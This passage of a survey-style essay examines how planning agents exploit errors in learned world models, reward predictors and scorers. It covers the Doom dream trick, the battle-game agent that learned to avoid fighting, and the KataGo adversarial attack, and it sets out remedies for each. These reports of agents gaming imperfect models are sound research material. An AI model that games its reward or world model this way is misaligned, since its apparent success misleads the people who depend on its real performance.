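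A sufficiently accurate model ranks a finite list of policies correctly. It can reverse two policies only if the errors in their values add up to more than the true gap between them. With an effective horizon of 10 and δ = 0.0001, each value is off by at most 0.009, so the model cannot reverse policies whose true values differ by more than 0.018. But longer lists tend to have smaller gaps, and even an agent with 2 actions in each of 10 states has 1,024 deterministic policies.

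### Rewriting model exploitation as reward hacking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that a wrong reward function can cause any reversal that a wrong world model causes. If π scores higher in the real world but π′ scores higher in the learned model, we can construct a reward that makes π′ score higher under the true transition model. This reward gives each state-action pair a value equal to the discounted number of times π′ reaches it minus the discounted number of times π does. For example, if a flawed model leads a Minecraft agent to open and close a chest instead of mining, the new reward is positive for handling the chest and negative for mining.

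This result is weaker than it may seem, because the construction works for any two policies that behave differently in the real world, whether or not a model has reversed their ranking. It also covers only one pair of policies at a time, so it doesn't give a single wrong goal that would explain everything the agent does.

An error in the reward function cannot always be translated into an error in the transition model. Suppose one reward function rewards jumping and another rewards crouching, and the agent must either always jump or always crouch. The two functions rank these policies in opposite orders. No error in the transition model could reverse the ranking, because the reward depends only on the agent's action, not on where it ends up.

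### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that some pairs of policies are ranked one way by the model and the opposite way in the real world, but this doesn't mean a planner will choose badly. For example, a Minecraft model might be perfect except that it predicts mostly black sheep, when most real sheep are white. Sheep colour has no effect on mining. Suppose one policy mines only when the nearest sheep is white, and another only when it is black. The first does better in the real world but worse in the model, so the model is exploitable. But the best policy ignores sheep, and the model predicts its value exactly, so a planner that finds the best policy in the model loses nothing.

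A planner also need not move toward a nearby reversal. In the example with p and q, a planner that follows the model's gradient raises q three times as fast as p. The true value still rises, at 60% of the rate that the best direction would give. More planning starts to lower the true value when the model's gradient and the true gradient are more than 90 degrees apart. This can happen near the real optimum, where little improvement is left but the model may still predict large improvements elsewhere.

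The theorem also doesn't imply that reversals tend to favour one kind of plan over another. Its definition is symmetric, so it still holds if the true and learned models are swapped. A consistent bias requires a shared pattern in the errors, such as larger errors for unfamiliar plans. The theorem therefore refutes the idea that a slightly wrong model preserves the order of all plans, but not Cannell's stronger claim that such errors cannot bias an agent toward a wrong utility function.

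### The safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* concedes that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety in practice. It therefore considers a version of the definition that ignores reversals up to size ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if policy π is better than policy π′ by more than ε in the real world, but worse by more than ε in the learned model.

For this to happen, the errors in the two policies' values must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them must exceed ε. If the tight simulation lemma limits every error to ε or less, no such reversal can occur. Setting the lemma's bound equal to ε and solving for the effective horizon gives the safe horizon:

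H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the square root is √400 = 20, and the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. A small example shows why it can't be longer. One state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other gives no reward and has no exit. In the real world, the first action always keeps the agent in the rewarding state, while the second has a 1% chance per step of moving it to the other state. The learned model swaps the effects of the two actions. At a horizon of 11, the agent chooses the second action and collects a reward of 10 instead of 11, a reversal of exactly 1. At any longer horizon, the reversal is larger.

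When ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model that is a hundred times as accurate, with δ = 0.0001, extends the safe horizon only to 101 steps. Dreamer 4's horizon of 333 steps would require δ to be about 1 in 110,000 for every state and action. A fixed tolerance is somewhat too strict for long plans, because a loss of 1 matters less out of 333 than out of 11. If the designer instead tolerates reversals worth up to 10% of the highest possible value, a horizon of 333 steps requires a δ of only about 1 in 3,000.

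Planning beyond the safe horizon removes the guarantee but doesn't make a large reversal likely. The same paper calculates the largest reversals for several pairs of three-state models at a horizon of 10, using policies that vary in a single probability:

| δ | Largest actual reversal | Largest reversal the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |
| 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |

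The pair with δ = 0.64 has a much larger reversal than the pair with δ = 0.81, so the size of the worst one-step error poorly predicts the harm. Whether the error affects the comparison between good and bad policies matters more. The researchers found the last two pairs by searching through random models, so these pairs may not be typical.

### Planning less far ahead

An agent can plan over a short horizon even when its task has a long one. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, show that this can improve its real performance, quite apart from saving computation. Let h be the effective horizon the agent plans with and h* the one that defines its task. Suppose the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and has estimated each transition from n observations. Then, except with probability c, its loss is at most

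(h* − h) + 2h² · √( log(2SAP/c) / 2n )

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and P is the number of policies that would be optimal under some transition model. The first term is the loss from neglecting distant rewards, which falls as the planning horizon grows. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which rises with the horizon.

P, the number of policies that are optimal under at least one transition model, links this result to the optimizer's curse. An agent that considers only immediate rewards has the same single optimal policy (barring ties) under every transition model, so model errors cannot change its choice. P grows as the horizon lengthens. With 10 states and 2 actions, it eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A shorter horizon therefore leaves fewer policies that model errors could make look best.

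Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random worlds of that size. They estimated a model of each world from between 5 and 50 runs of 10 random actions each. The task's discount factor was 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps. Even with 50 runs, the best discount factor for planning averaged less than 0.65, an effective horizon of under 3 steps. More data made longer planning worthwhile. In a related test, as the planning horizon grew, policies always scored better in the learned model, but their performance in the true environment first improved and then declined. Similarly, in a tree search with an accurate simulator but a limited number of simulations, the best search depth increased with the number of simulations.

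In these random worlds, each action leads at random to one of five states, so the effects of an early choice soon fade and short planning works well. But a short horizon also biases an agent toward quick rewards. A Minecraft agent that looked only three steps ahead would rarely start digging for diamonds.

The best planning horizon depends on the amount of data, but an agent can estimate it. Jiang and colleagues divided the data into three parts, planned with a model learned from two of them, and scored the resulting policy in a model learned from the third. They repeated this with each part held out in turn and chose the discount factor with the best average score. At every amount of data they tested, this did nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor. But their models were wrong only because data were scarce, so the experiments did not test whether the method can detect a flaw that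 all the models share.

A short horizon also gives little protection against an error with a quick predicted payoff. The agent with the tool-doubling chest only needs to look two actions ahead to prefer the chest to mining. The safe-horizon formula allows for such cases because, as δ approaches 1, the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε, which is 2 steps for a tolerance of 1.

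## What agents do when they plan inside a learned model

The main theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that almost any flawed world model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Experiments are needed to find out whether training actually leads agents to the policies that a model overrates. The basic test is to train a policy inside a learned model, run that policy in the real environment, and compare the two scores.

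### The Doom agent

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber ran a well-known early version of this test in their 2018 paper *World Models*, which shares its title with the 2026 survey. Their agent plays a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network to predict the next compressed image and whether the agent dies. They then trained a small policy entirely inside the network's simulation of the game, which they called a dream.

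In early trials, the agent found a way of moving that sometimes kept the dream's monsters from shooting at all. It could also make a forming fireball disappear by moving in a certain way. No such trick exists in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the policy could read the network's internal state, which is like letting a player see the game engine's memory. They add that such policies usually fail because they visit states unlike those in the training data.

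Their remedy was to make the dream noisier. The network predicts a probability distribution for the next image, and a setting called temperature controls how random the samples from it are. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested each over 100 real games:

| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
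| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, and an average above 750 counts as solving it. Noise in the model's predictions makes tricks harder to find, probably because a trick that relies on one exact sequence of predictions stops working when they vary. Too much noise makes the simulated game so hard that the agent learns less.

The first row shows a different problem from the fireball trick. At a temperature of 0.1, the dream's monsters never shoot, whatever the agent does, so nearly every policy gets a nearly perfect score and the agent has nothing to learn from. This alone could explain why it did no better than random play. The fireball trick is clearer evidence of model exploitation, but the paper reports no separate scores for it.

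In the last two rows, the dream score was closer to the real score for the worse policy. The agent trained at 1.30 had a dream score within 21 steps of its real one. The agent trained at 1.15 did much better in the real game, although its dream score was 174 steps too low.

### Newer measurements

Many robotics researchers now train policies inside video world models, which predict the camera images that would follow a robot's actions. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, stood in for the real world, and the video model was the learned approximation of it.

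During training, the success rate inside the video model could keep rising while the success rate in LIBERO lagged behind. For example, a grasp can succeed in the predicted images but fail when the robot tries it. A second network judges success from the predicted images, so it rewards the policy for that grasp. Although the model's errors reduced the gain, training in the original model still raised real success on two groups of tasks from 50.0% to 75.8%.

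*When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026) reports a far larger gap for DreamerV3, the predecessor of Dreamer 4, on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. After 500,000 steps, the average imagined reward was 1.50 and the average real reward was 0.03, a ratio of 50. This is a preprint by a single independent researcher, so the figure needs confirmation. The ratio was already 50 after 100,000 steps, when the two rewards were 0.10 and 0.002, so it mainly reflects how rarely the agent earned any real reward. In a version of the maze that gives frequent rewards, the gap stayed below 0.05, which suggests that the error came more from the learned reward predictor than from the predicted movements. Khassanov proposes three remedies and predicts that they would shrink the gap about 14-fold, but has not measured their effect.

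In other cases the predictions are close to what happens. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task in which an agent swings a two-part pendulum upright, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests this is likely because the agent plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step. Each new plan starts from what really happened, so an error in the previous prediction doesn't carry over.

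*PlayWorld* (2026) uses a robot world model to predict how often different policies will succeed. Each policy had 20 real trials and 50 simulated ones, and the predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.88. This result is encouraging for comparing existing policies, but it is weaker evidence about training, which favours policies whose success rates the model overestimates.

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) gives the most detailed record of an exploit. The paper uses a battle game in which two teams of five heroes fight over lanes and towers for up to 6,000 time steps. One policy controlled all five heroes on a team. Kieto trained the policy only inside a learned model, in imagined games of 1,400 steps, and tested it after every update in real games against the software's built-in opponent.

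Two training runs reached about 30 wins in 60 real games. Wins in both then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates, and did so again each time Kieto reset the policy. A lower learning rate made each update smaller but did not delay the collapse. Kills and deaths in the real games fell along with wins (correlations of 0.84 and 0.82) because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The learned model overstated how much experience heroes gain by staying safe, and the reward function penalised deaths, so avoiding fights scored well in the model's simulated games.

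Nothing that Kieto measured inside the model revealed the collapse. Imagined reward, for example, had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins. Kieto concludes that exploitation cannot be detected from inside the model, but the evidence covers only the quantities tested, such as rewards, deaths and the randomness of the policy. Kieto did not test an estimate of the model's uncertainty, which several of the remedies below rely on.

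### Shorter imagined runs

MBPO, which Michael Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts each imagined run from a state the agent has actually visited and stops it after a few steps, so errors have little time to build up. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *COPlanner*, object that short runs limit how far ahead the agent can plan with its model. Dreamer agents, which typically imagine 15 to 20 steps, make up for this limit with a learned estimate of the value of the last imagined state, but that estimate can also be wrong.

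Jiang, Zhou and colleagues use a variant for robot tasks. They start some imagined runs shortly before the point where the policy tends to fail, such as a difficult grasp, so the model doesn't have to predict the whole approach. Without this step, average success on the two groups of tasks fell from 82.5% to 79.7%. The method needs recordings that reach the likely failure point, and the researchers have to decide where that point is in each task.

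### Penalties for uncertainty

Another approach is to lower the reward wherever the model is unsure. Tianhe Yu and colleagues did this in a 2020 method called MOPO, designed for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. The agent optimises

R̃(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's uncertainty about what action a will do in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The usual way to estimate u is to train several models, called an ensemble, and measure how much their predictions differ.

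Suppose the agent that expects a chest to duplicate its tools plans with an ensemble of five models. One model predicts an extra tool each time the agent opens the chest, and the other four predict none. The average prediction is 0.2 extra tools, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If u is the standard deviation and λ is 1, each opening scores −0.2 after the penalty, so repeating the trick lowers the plan's score further. But if all five models predict the extra tool, the penalty is zero and the trick keeps its full score. An ensemble therefore detects errors that differ between its models, such as those due to chance in training, but not errors they all share.

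The penalty also discourages useful but unfamiliar plans. MOReL, a 2020 method by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, makes this trade-off starker. If the models disagree by more than a set threshold, the imagined run moves to an absorbing state with a very low reward and no exit. The agent learns to stay where it has data. The designer has to choose the threshold, and *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a strict one throws away useful imagined experience, while a loose one lets in states that the model cannot predict.

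Foffano (2022), in *REAL Reinforcement Learning*, goes further and trains the policy against an adversary that picks the worst model in the ensemble for each step:

π = arg max over policies of [ min over models of value ]

On small control tasks, optimising a policy against an adversary that picks the worst model from an ensemble gave better real performance than treating the learned model as accurate. However, the resulting policy may reject plans that would have worked. The adversary can also choose only among the models in the ensemble (three, in these experiments), so if they all share an error, it cannot pick a model without that error.

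Wang and colleagues argue that penalties for uncertainty usually come too late, because they apply to imagined steps that the model has already generated. Their planner looks several steps ahead and avoids actions that lead toward uncertain states. When the agent acts in the real environment, they turn the penalty into a bonus, so the agent seeks out states where the predicted reward is high and the models disagree. Exploits are likely in these states, and visiting them produces data that correct the model. Performance rose by 9.6% to 32.8% on three sets of control tasks. However, the method needs extra computation at each step, and the agent deliberately tries actions whose results it can't predict, which is acceptable in a simulator but could be dangerous elsewhere.

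In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a separate network to score how unreliable each of a video model's predicted clips is. They generate clips from recorded actions, compare them with what the camera recorded, and train the network to predict the mismatch H, a number between 0 and 1. The policy's reward is the original multiplied by (1 − αH). With a small α, the policy improved slowly, while a large α can discard clips that are still useful despite visual flaws. The best value was 0.3 for two groups of LIBERO tasks and 1 for a third, so α needs tuning.

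Average success in LIBERO was 63.7%, up from 48.7% before training. A version of WoVR that never updates its world model reached 60.9%. On a real humanoid robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for the untrained policy. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. The reliability score is also a learned estimate, so a policy may find clips that the scoring network wrongly rates as reliable.

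### Limits on the plans

A designer can restrict the planner instead of changing the rewards. Arumugam and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe exploitation as a form of overfitting, in which the planner fits its behaviour to errors in the model much as a flexible curve fits noise in data. They used regularisation to limit the plans that the planner considers, and all three versions they tried reduced the overfitting. Planning over a shorter horizon has a similar effect.

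Kieto stopped the collapse with a restriction of this kind. The training objective penalised KL divergence between the current policy and an anchor, the policy that had done best in real games so far. A new policy replaced the anchor only if it won at least nine more games out of 300 on fresh starting conditions. In separate tests, removing the death penalty from the reward delayed the collapse by about ten updates, while the anchor prevented it.

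With both changes, the policy's win rate in real games rose from 53% to 70%. The 70% figure covers only the favourable side, since no policy ever won from the other. The supplied opponent did better from that side, winning every game when it played against itself.

The anchor keeps the policy near behaviour that has already worked, but finding out what works takes a lot of real experience. The project used about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between policies. The final policy won 74% of the games used to select it and 70% of games not used in any decision, a small optimizer's curse.

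Removing the death penalty is a different kind of repair because it changes the reward function to compensate for an error in the world model. Kieto also halved the reward for experience, since the model overstated it. This can work because the planner responds only to total predicted reward. But the adjusted rewards suit one set of model errors, and a later, more accurate model might require the original rewards.

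### Fresh data from the current policy

All of these methods leave the model's errors in place. To correct them, the agent has to collect new data, preferably with its current policy. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that as training changes the policy, the agent reaches states that are rare in the old data, and a fixed model fails most often there. Ha and Schmidhuber had already proposed alternating between collecting data and retraining the model, although their own tasks were simple enough that one round sufficed.

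Kieto's measurements show that a model's errors can be local. The model predicted the right number of tower falls on games like those in its original training data, but 1.79 times the real number on the policy's own games. Retraining the model on recent games brought its predictions to within 16% of the real number. With the training method otherwise unchanged, this raised the real win rate by 9.2 percentage points (95% interval 3.5 to 14.7).

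More data of the old kind helps much less, as a comparison by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues shows:

| Recordings used to train the world model | Success in LIBERO |
|---|---|
| 1,500 from the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 from the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the original policy and 1,000 from the improved one | 82.5% |

After the update, the success rate inside the model also moved back toward the real one. The full method raised success from 51% to 80% on one real robot arm and from 16% to 29% on another. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), training inside a video model improved success on two real-world tasks, and refining the model with the new policy's results added another 13.3% on average.

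Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, use exploits to find where the model needs more data. They train policies that earn artificially high rewards by exploiting errors in the world model or the reward model, run those policies on the real robot, and retrain on the results. For a humanoid that had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it, seven rounds of this supplied 4.4 of the 20.9 hours of training data.

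Collecting fresh data requires access to the real environment, and some of the recorded attempts will fail. An agent that learns only from existing recordings, as Dreamer 4 did, gets no fresh data. A failed attempt does little harm when a robot is reaching for a box, but collecting data this way would be a poor choice for a plan whose failure nobody could undo.

### Do exploits outlast retraining?

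An exploit depends on a particular error in the model, so correcting the error should remove the agent's reason to use it. The robot experiments mostly fit this account. In WoVR, a single update brought imagined and real success closer together, and the policy kept improving on the real task. In the fireball case, just changing the dream's temperature was enough to stop the trick from preventing good real performance. Nothing in these cases suggests that the agent had acquired a lasting aim of its own, such as producing convincing pictures of a grasp.

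Amigo and colleagues' seven rounds show that one correction may not be enough. A planner that loses one exploit can search for another, and the paper does not establish how many of the later rounds dealt with new exploits rather than remnants of old ones. If the exploits were new and unrelated, the agent would exploit one error after another, with no consistent direction.

The battle game is the strongest evidence that the bias has a consistent direction. In two separate runs, the policy repeatedly learned to avoid fighting, even though the model was training on the most recent games throughout. This is a consistent bias, but showing that the policy was competently pursuing another goal would require evidence that it kept avoiding fights by new means when circumstances changed. Kieto did not test this, and the behaviour did not become dominant again once the anchor was in place.

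The policy that won 70% of its games also retained some of the model's influence. The model reproduced only 17% of real stuns (attacks that briefly disable a hero), and heroes died 2.4 times less often in it than in the real game. The policy stunned its target before 7% of its kills, compared with 26% for the supplied opponent, and its heroes grouped together 9% of the time, compared with 54%. It also lost 3.3 heroes for every kill, although the missing death penalty may account for part of that. It won by pressuring towers across the map, which the model represented well. Kieto infers that the policy inherited the model's strengths and weaknesses. More training in the same model would not teach a policy the value of a tactic whose effects the model leaves out.

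How long an exploit lasts may also depend on when the agent plans. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes agents that use predictions to choose their next action from agents that train a policy on imagined experience, which carries prediction errors into the policy and its value estimates. An agent that chooses each action from predictions can drop an exploit as soon as its model improves, but a trained policy keeps the exploit until further training removes it. None of these experiments measured how long that takes. Kieto, for instance, reset the collapsed policies to an earlier version instead of waiting to see whether they would recover.

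## What limited search adds to the error

A planner with a perfect world model and the right utility function can still choose badly, because it has time to examine only some plans, and often only the beginning of each. More computation fixes some of these mistakes, but it can also make the agent's choices worse by leading the planner to errors that a weaker search would have missed.

### The horizon effect

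Suppose plan A gives a reward of 10 at step 3 and −50 at step 8, while plan B gives only a reward of 5 at step 3. Without discounting, A totals −40 and B totals 5. A planner that looks only five steps ahead scores them at 10 and 5, so it picks A, just as it would if the reward at step 8 did not matter.

A chess program stops searching at some depth and scores the positions it has reached with an evaluation function, such as a count of the pieces. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, traced unpredictable errors to the interaction between that function and the rules for stopping, and called this the horizon effect. For example, a program that searches six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, may find that it loses its queen on the sixth. If sacrificing a rook would delay that loss until the eighth move, the search counts only the lost rook. The program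 gives up the rook and later loses the queen as well.

A planner with a fixed cut-off favours plans that bring gains forward and push costs back, and it can do this repeatedly. Suppose an agent can keep a debt of 50 five steps away by paying 1 at every step, and the debt falls due five steps after the agent stops paying. A planner with a five-step horizon always makes one more payment, because that moves the debt out of range. After a hundred steps the agent has paid 100 and still owes 50. A planner that looked 60 steps ahead would stop paying at once and settle the debt.

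This bias is consistent, and it can arise even when the world model and utility function contain no errors. Cannell's stronger claim, that imperfect planning can't push an agent toward a wrong objective, therefore fails if a consistent bias counts as such a push. But an agent with a short horizon differs from one that gives step 8 no weight. Once the short-horizon agent has carried out the first three steps of plan A, the loss at step 8 comes within its horizon, and it would give up 20 to cancel that loss if it could, whereas the other agent would give up nothing.

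Searching eight steps ahead corrects the choice between A and B without any new data, but with 30 options at each step, three more steps multiply the number of sequences by 27,000. Chess programs therefore extend the search mainly where a position is unsettled, such as in the middle of an exchange of pieces. Threats that develop slowly can still lie beyond the search depth, and human players used to exploit this by building advantages too gradually for a program to detect in time. Searching further also helps only as far as the world model's predictions hold, which is why planning fewer steps ahead can protect an agent with a poor model.

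### When deeper search plays worse

A planner can reduce the horizon effect by estimating what will happen after the cut-off. MuZero and the Dreamer agents do this with learned value estimates. The planner then compares many estimates, so the optimizer's curse applies to them too. Deeper search still usually helps in chess. Faster hardware, which allowed deeper search, was a key reason for the success of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer.

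*Pathology in Single Agent Search* (2005) recounts that around 1980, Nau and Beal independently found that looking ahead made evaluations less reliable in their models. They had been trying to explain why looking ahead makes a chess program's evaluations more reliable. Both studied minimax search, which assumes each player chooses the best available move. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent.

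The effect appears in a small example where every position offers two moves, and exactly one move from a won position keeps the win. The evaluation function is wrong about 10% of positions at every depth, with independent errors, and the planner breaks ties at random.

| Levels searched below each candidate move | Chance of choosing the winning move |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 4 | 73% |
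| 6 | 64% |
| 8 | 57% |

In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. If the planner misjudges either of them, the lost position looks won, which happens 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. Further levels add more opportunities for such mistakes, and the choice of move becomes closer to random. The agent plays worse here, but its errors favour no particular kind of losing move, so they don't bias it toward another objective.

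Real games rarely behave this way. The most common explanation is that nearby positions in real games tend to have similar values, whereas in early models those values were independent. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) adds that models with only two possible values tend to be pathological, while a model whose positions have real-number values is not. Minimaxing removes the highest and lowest values at each level, so a game with few distinct values soon has only two left. This happens faster when players have many moves to choose from.

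Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, compared two evaluation functions in the same program. Deeper search made play worse when the function recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised wins at various levels. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, brought together the explanations for this pathology and concluded that it is strongest when there are many moves per position, neighbouring positions have little similarity and the evaluation function is coarse. They found it in certain parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah, but it was not widespread.

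Monte-Carlo tree search, a newer method that AlphaGo used, is also vulnerable. It adds one position at a time to its tree, searches promising moves more, and scores each move by the average result beneath it. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) tested it on artificial games in which they could set the critical rate, the probability that a wrong move turns a win into a loss. They generated 500 games for each setting and ran the search for 10 to 100,000 iterations.

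Nguyen and Ramanujan found that when every wrong move lost the game, longer searches led to worse moves in every version they tried. At a critical rate of 0.9, the decline appeared mainly when there were many moves per position and the search spread its effort evenly. At 0.5, it almost disappeared. In chess, 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled had an estimated critical rate above 0.9, but neighbouring chess positions also have similarities that their games lack. They leave open whether the same decline occurs in practical applications.

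They also proved that this search can get worse even if its evaluation function is perfect. If it explores too evenly, the shares of won positions beneath good and bad moves converge as the tree deepens, so the averages no longer distinguish the moves. The proof requires an extreme exploration setting, about 330 for a search of 100 positions with values of 1 or −1, but the decline appeared at much lower settings in the experiments.

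Deeper search can also lead to worse actions when there is no opponent. Luštrek and Bulitko's *Thinking Too Much* reports this effect in pathfinding, where a single agent looks a limited distance ahead and estimates the rest of the route.

### A perfect model with untested estimates

Learned estimates can do far more damage when training depends on them. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. These agents typically train on short imagined runs that start from recorded states, and they estimate the value of whatever comes after a run ends. Researchers had attributed the agents' failures to errors in the world model. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator's exact dynamics and changing nothing else.

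The table gives normalised benchmark scores for three simulated robots. The existing method is MOBILE, one of the strongest at the time, and RAVL is the remedy Sims and colleagues propose.

| Robot (medium-quality recordings) | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, exact model | RAVL, exact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Halfcheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |

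With the exact model, the first two robots nearly stopped functioning. The cause lies in how the agent learns values. After each imagined step from state s to state s′, it updates its estimate Q of the value of taking action a in s:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the step and a′ is the action the policy would take next. The update uses the estimate for s′ to correct the estimate for s. Some states are so far from the recordings that a run can reach them only on its last step. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. They appear in the update as s′ but never as s, so the agent uses their estimated values without ever correcting them. If one of those estimates is too high, the error spreads backward to earlier states, and the policy learns to move toward the overrated state.

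Sims and colleagues demonstrated this failure in a simple test with a point moving around a plane. The dynamics were known exactly, but training used runs of 10 steps instead of the full 30. Performance rose at first. After about 25 rounds of training, the policy began to head for states whose values had never been checked, and after about 160 its performance collapsed. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary state at the edge of reach, regardless of the reward function. When they supplied correct values for the edge-of-reach states alone, which made up 0.4% of states during training, the agent learned the task.

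Model exploitation doesn't explain the benchmark results either. The learned values grew so large that the model would have had to predict rewards of around 100 million per step, but the predicted rewards stayed below 10. The usual penalties for model uncertainty had helped by accident, because models tend to be least certain far from the recordings, where edge-of-reach states usually lie. An exact model has no uncertainty, so the penalties fall to zero and no longer help. So if an uncertainty penalty improves an agent, that alone doesn't show that model errors were the problem. RAVL instead trains several value estimates and uses the lowest, which penalises states where the estimates disagree.

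Cannell's point that learned estimates only save computation holds for his ideal agent, which has no limit on computation. For an agent that trains on short runs, the estimates can determine what the policy is optimised for, even if the world model is perfect and the rewards are correct. Full-length runs in an exact model would remove this problem, because they would be equivalent to practice in the real environment. In a learned model, prediction errors build up over longer runs, so a designer has to balance them against errors from the learned estimates. Sims and colleagues point out that the learned models are very accurate on their benchmarks, and that other tasks may suffer from both problems at once.

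### Superhuman Go programs

Go programs also combine exact rules with learned estimates. The rules determine the result of every move, so the program needs no learned transition model, and the goal of winning is easy to specify. A search that could play out every continuation would never lose from a winning position, against any opponent. Real programs cannot do this, so they rely on a neural network to judge positions and suggest moves.

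Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponents won more than 97% of games at superhuman settings by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. The same attack worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

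Versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the core weakness. Ordinary games had made the program's estimates excellent on average, but this gave little protection from an opponent that searched for the exceptions. In the edge-of-reach experiments, the agent's own optimisation found the exceptions without anyone looking for them.

### Weak search that hides a flaw

Machine translation is the clearest case of search errors improving results. A neural translation model calculates the probability of any possible translation word by word, and a search looks for the most probable one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 items, there are more possible translations of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe. Programs therefore use beam search, which extends a fixed number of the most probable partial translations and drops the rest.

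Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found an exact way to search for a model's most probable translation. Every added word lowers a translation's probability, so the search can discard a partial translation as soon as it is less probable than the best complete one found so far. They used this search to translate 2,169 English sentences into German and scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

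| Search method | BLEU | Sentences where search missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate at a time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model assigned the highest probability to an empty translation. This bias toward short outputs can arise because a translation's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. If each word of a good 20-word translation has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. An empty translation with a probability of 0.001 would rank higher. For sentences of more than 40 words or word fragments, the empty translation was almost always the most probable.

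Beam search avoids most of this damage because it drops the empty translation early, when partial translations score higher. Quality peaked at a beam of 10, and the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows that it declines with larger beams as the translations become too short. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that these models need "just the right amount of beam search errors".

They also tried to repair the score. When they required a translation to be at least a quarter as long as the original, exact search produced many translations only slightly longer than the minimum. The restriction prevented the shortest translations but didn't remove the bias towards short ones. When they instead fixed the length at that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 on a subset of the sentences, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search. Exact search therefore did harm because the score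 was wrong about length, not because exact search is harmful in itself.

Unlike the random mistakes in the game-tree example, this bias has the same direction across models. Three different network designs gave the empty translation the highest probability for 41% to 52% of sentences, and a larger, better model still did so for 26%. Beam-search output alone would not have revealed the problem. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) therefore proposes using exact search to find a model's top-ranked translations and evaluating the model on those, so that heuristic search can't hide the model's errors.

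### Picking the best of many answers

Developers of language models often use a simpler form of search called best-of-N. The model writes N answers to a question, a second network scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. The scorer serves as the utility function, so any flaw in it is an error in that function, but N determines how often the flaw affects the choice.

Suppose 95% of answers have a true quality between 0 and 0.95 and the scorer ranks them correctly, but the other 5% are worthless and the scorer ranks them above all the rest. Best-of-N then returns a worthless answer whenever the sample contains one. The average true quality is

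N/(N + 1) · 0.95^(N + 1)

which is 0.45 for a single answer, 0.62 for N = 4, 0.39 for N = 16 and 0.04 for N = 64. If only 1 answer in 1,000 is of the worthless kind, quality peaks much later, at 0.94 for N = 31, but it still falls to 0.37 by N = 1,000. A rarer flaw takes more search to find.

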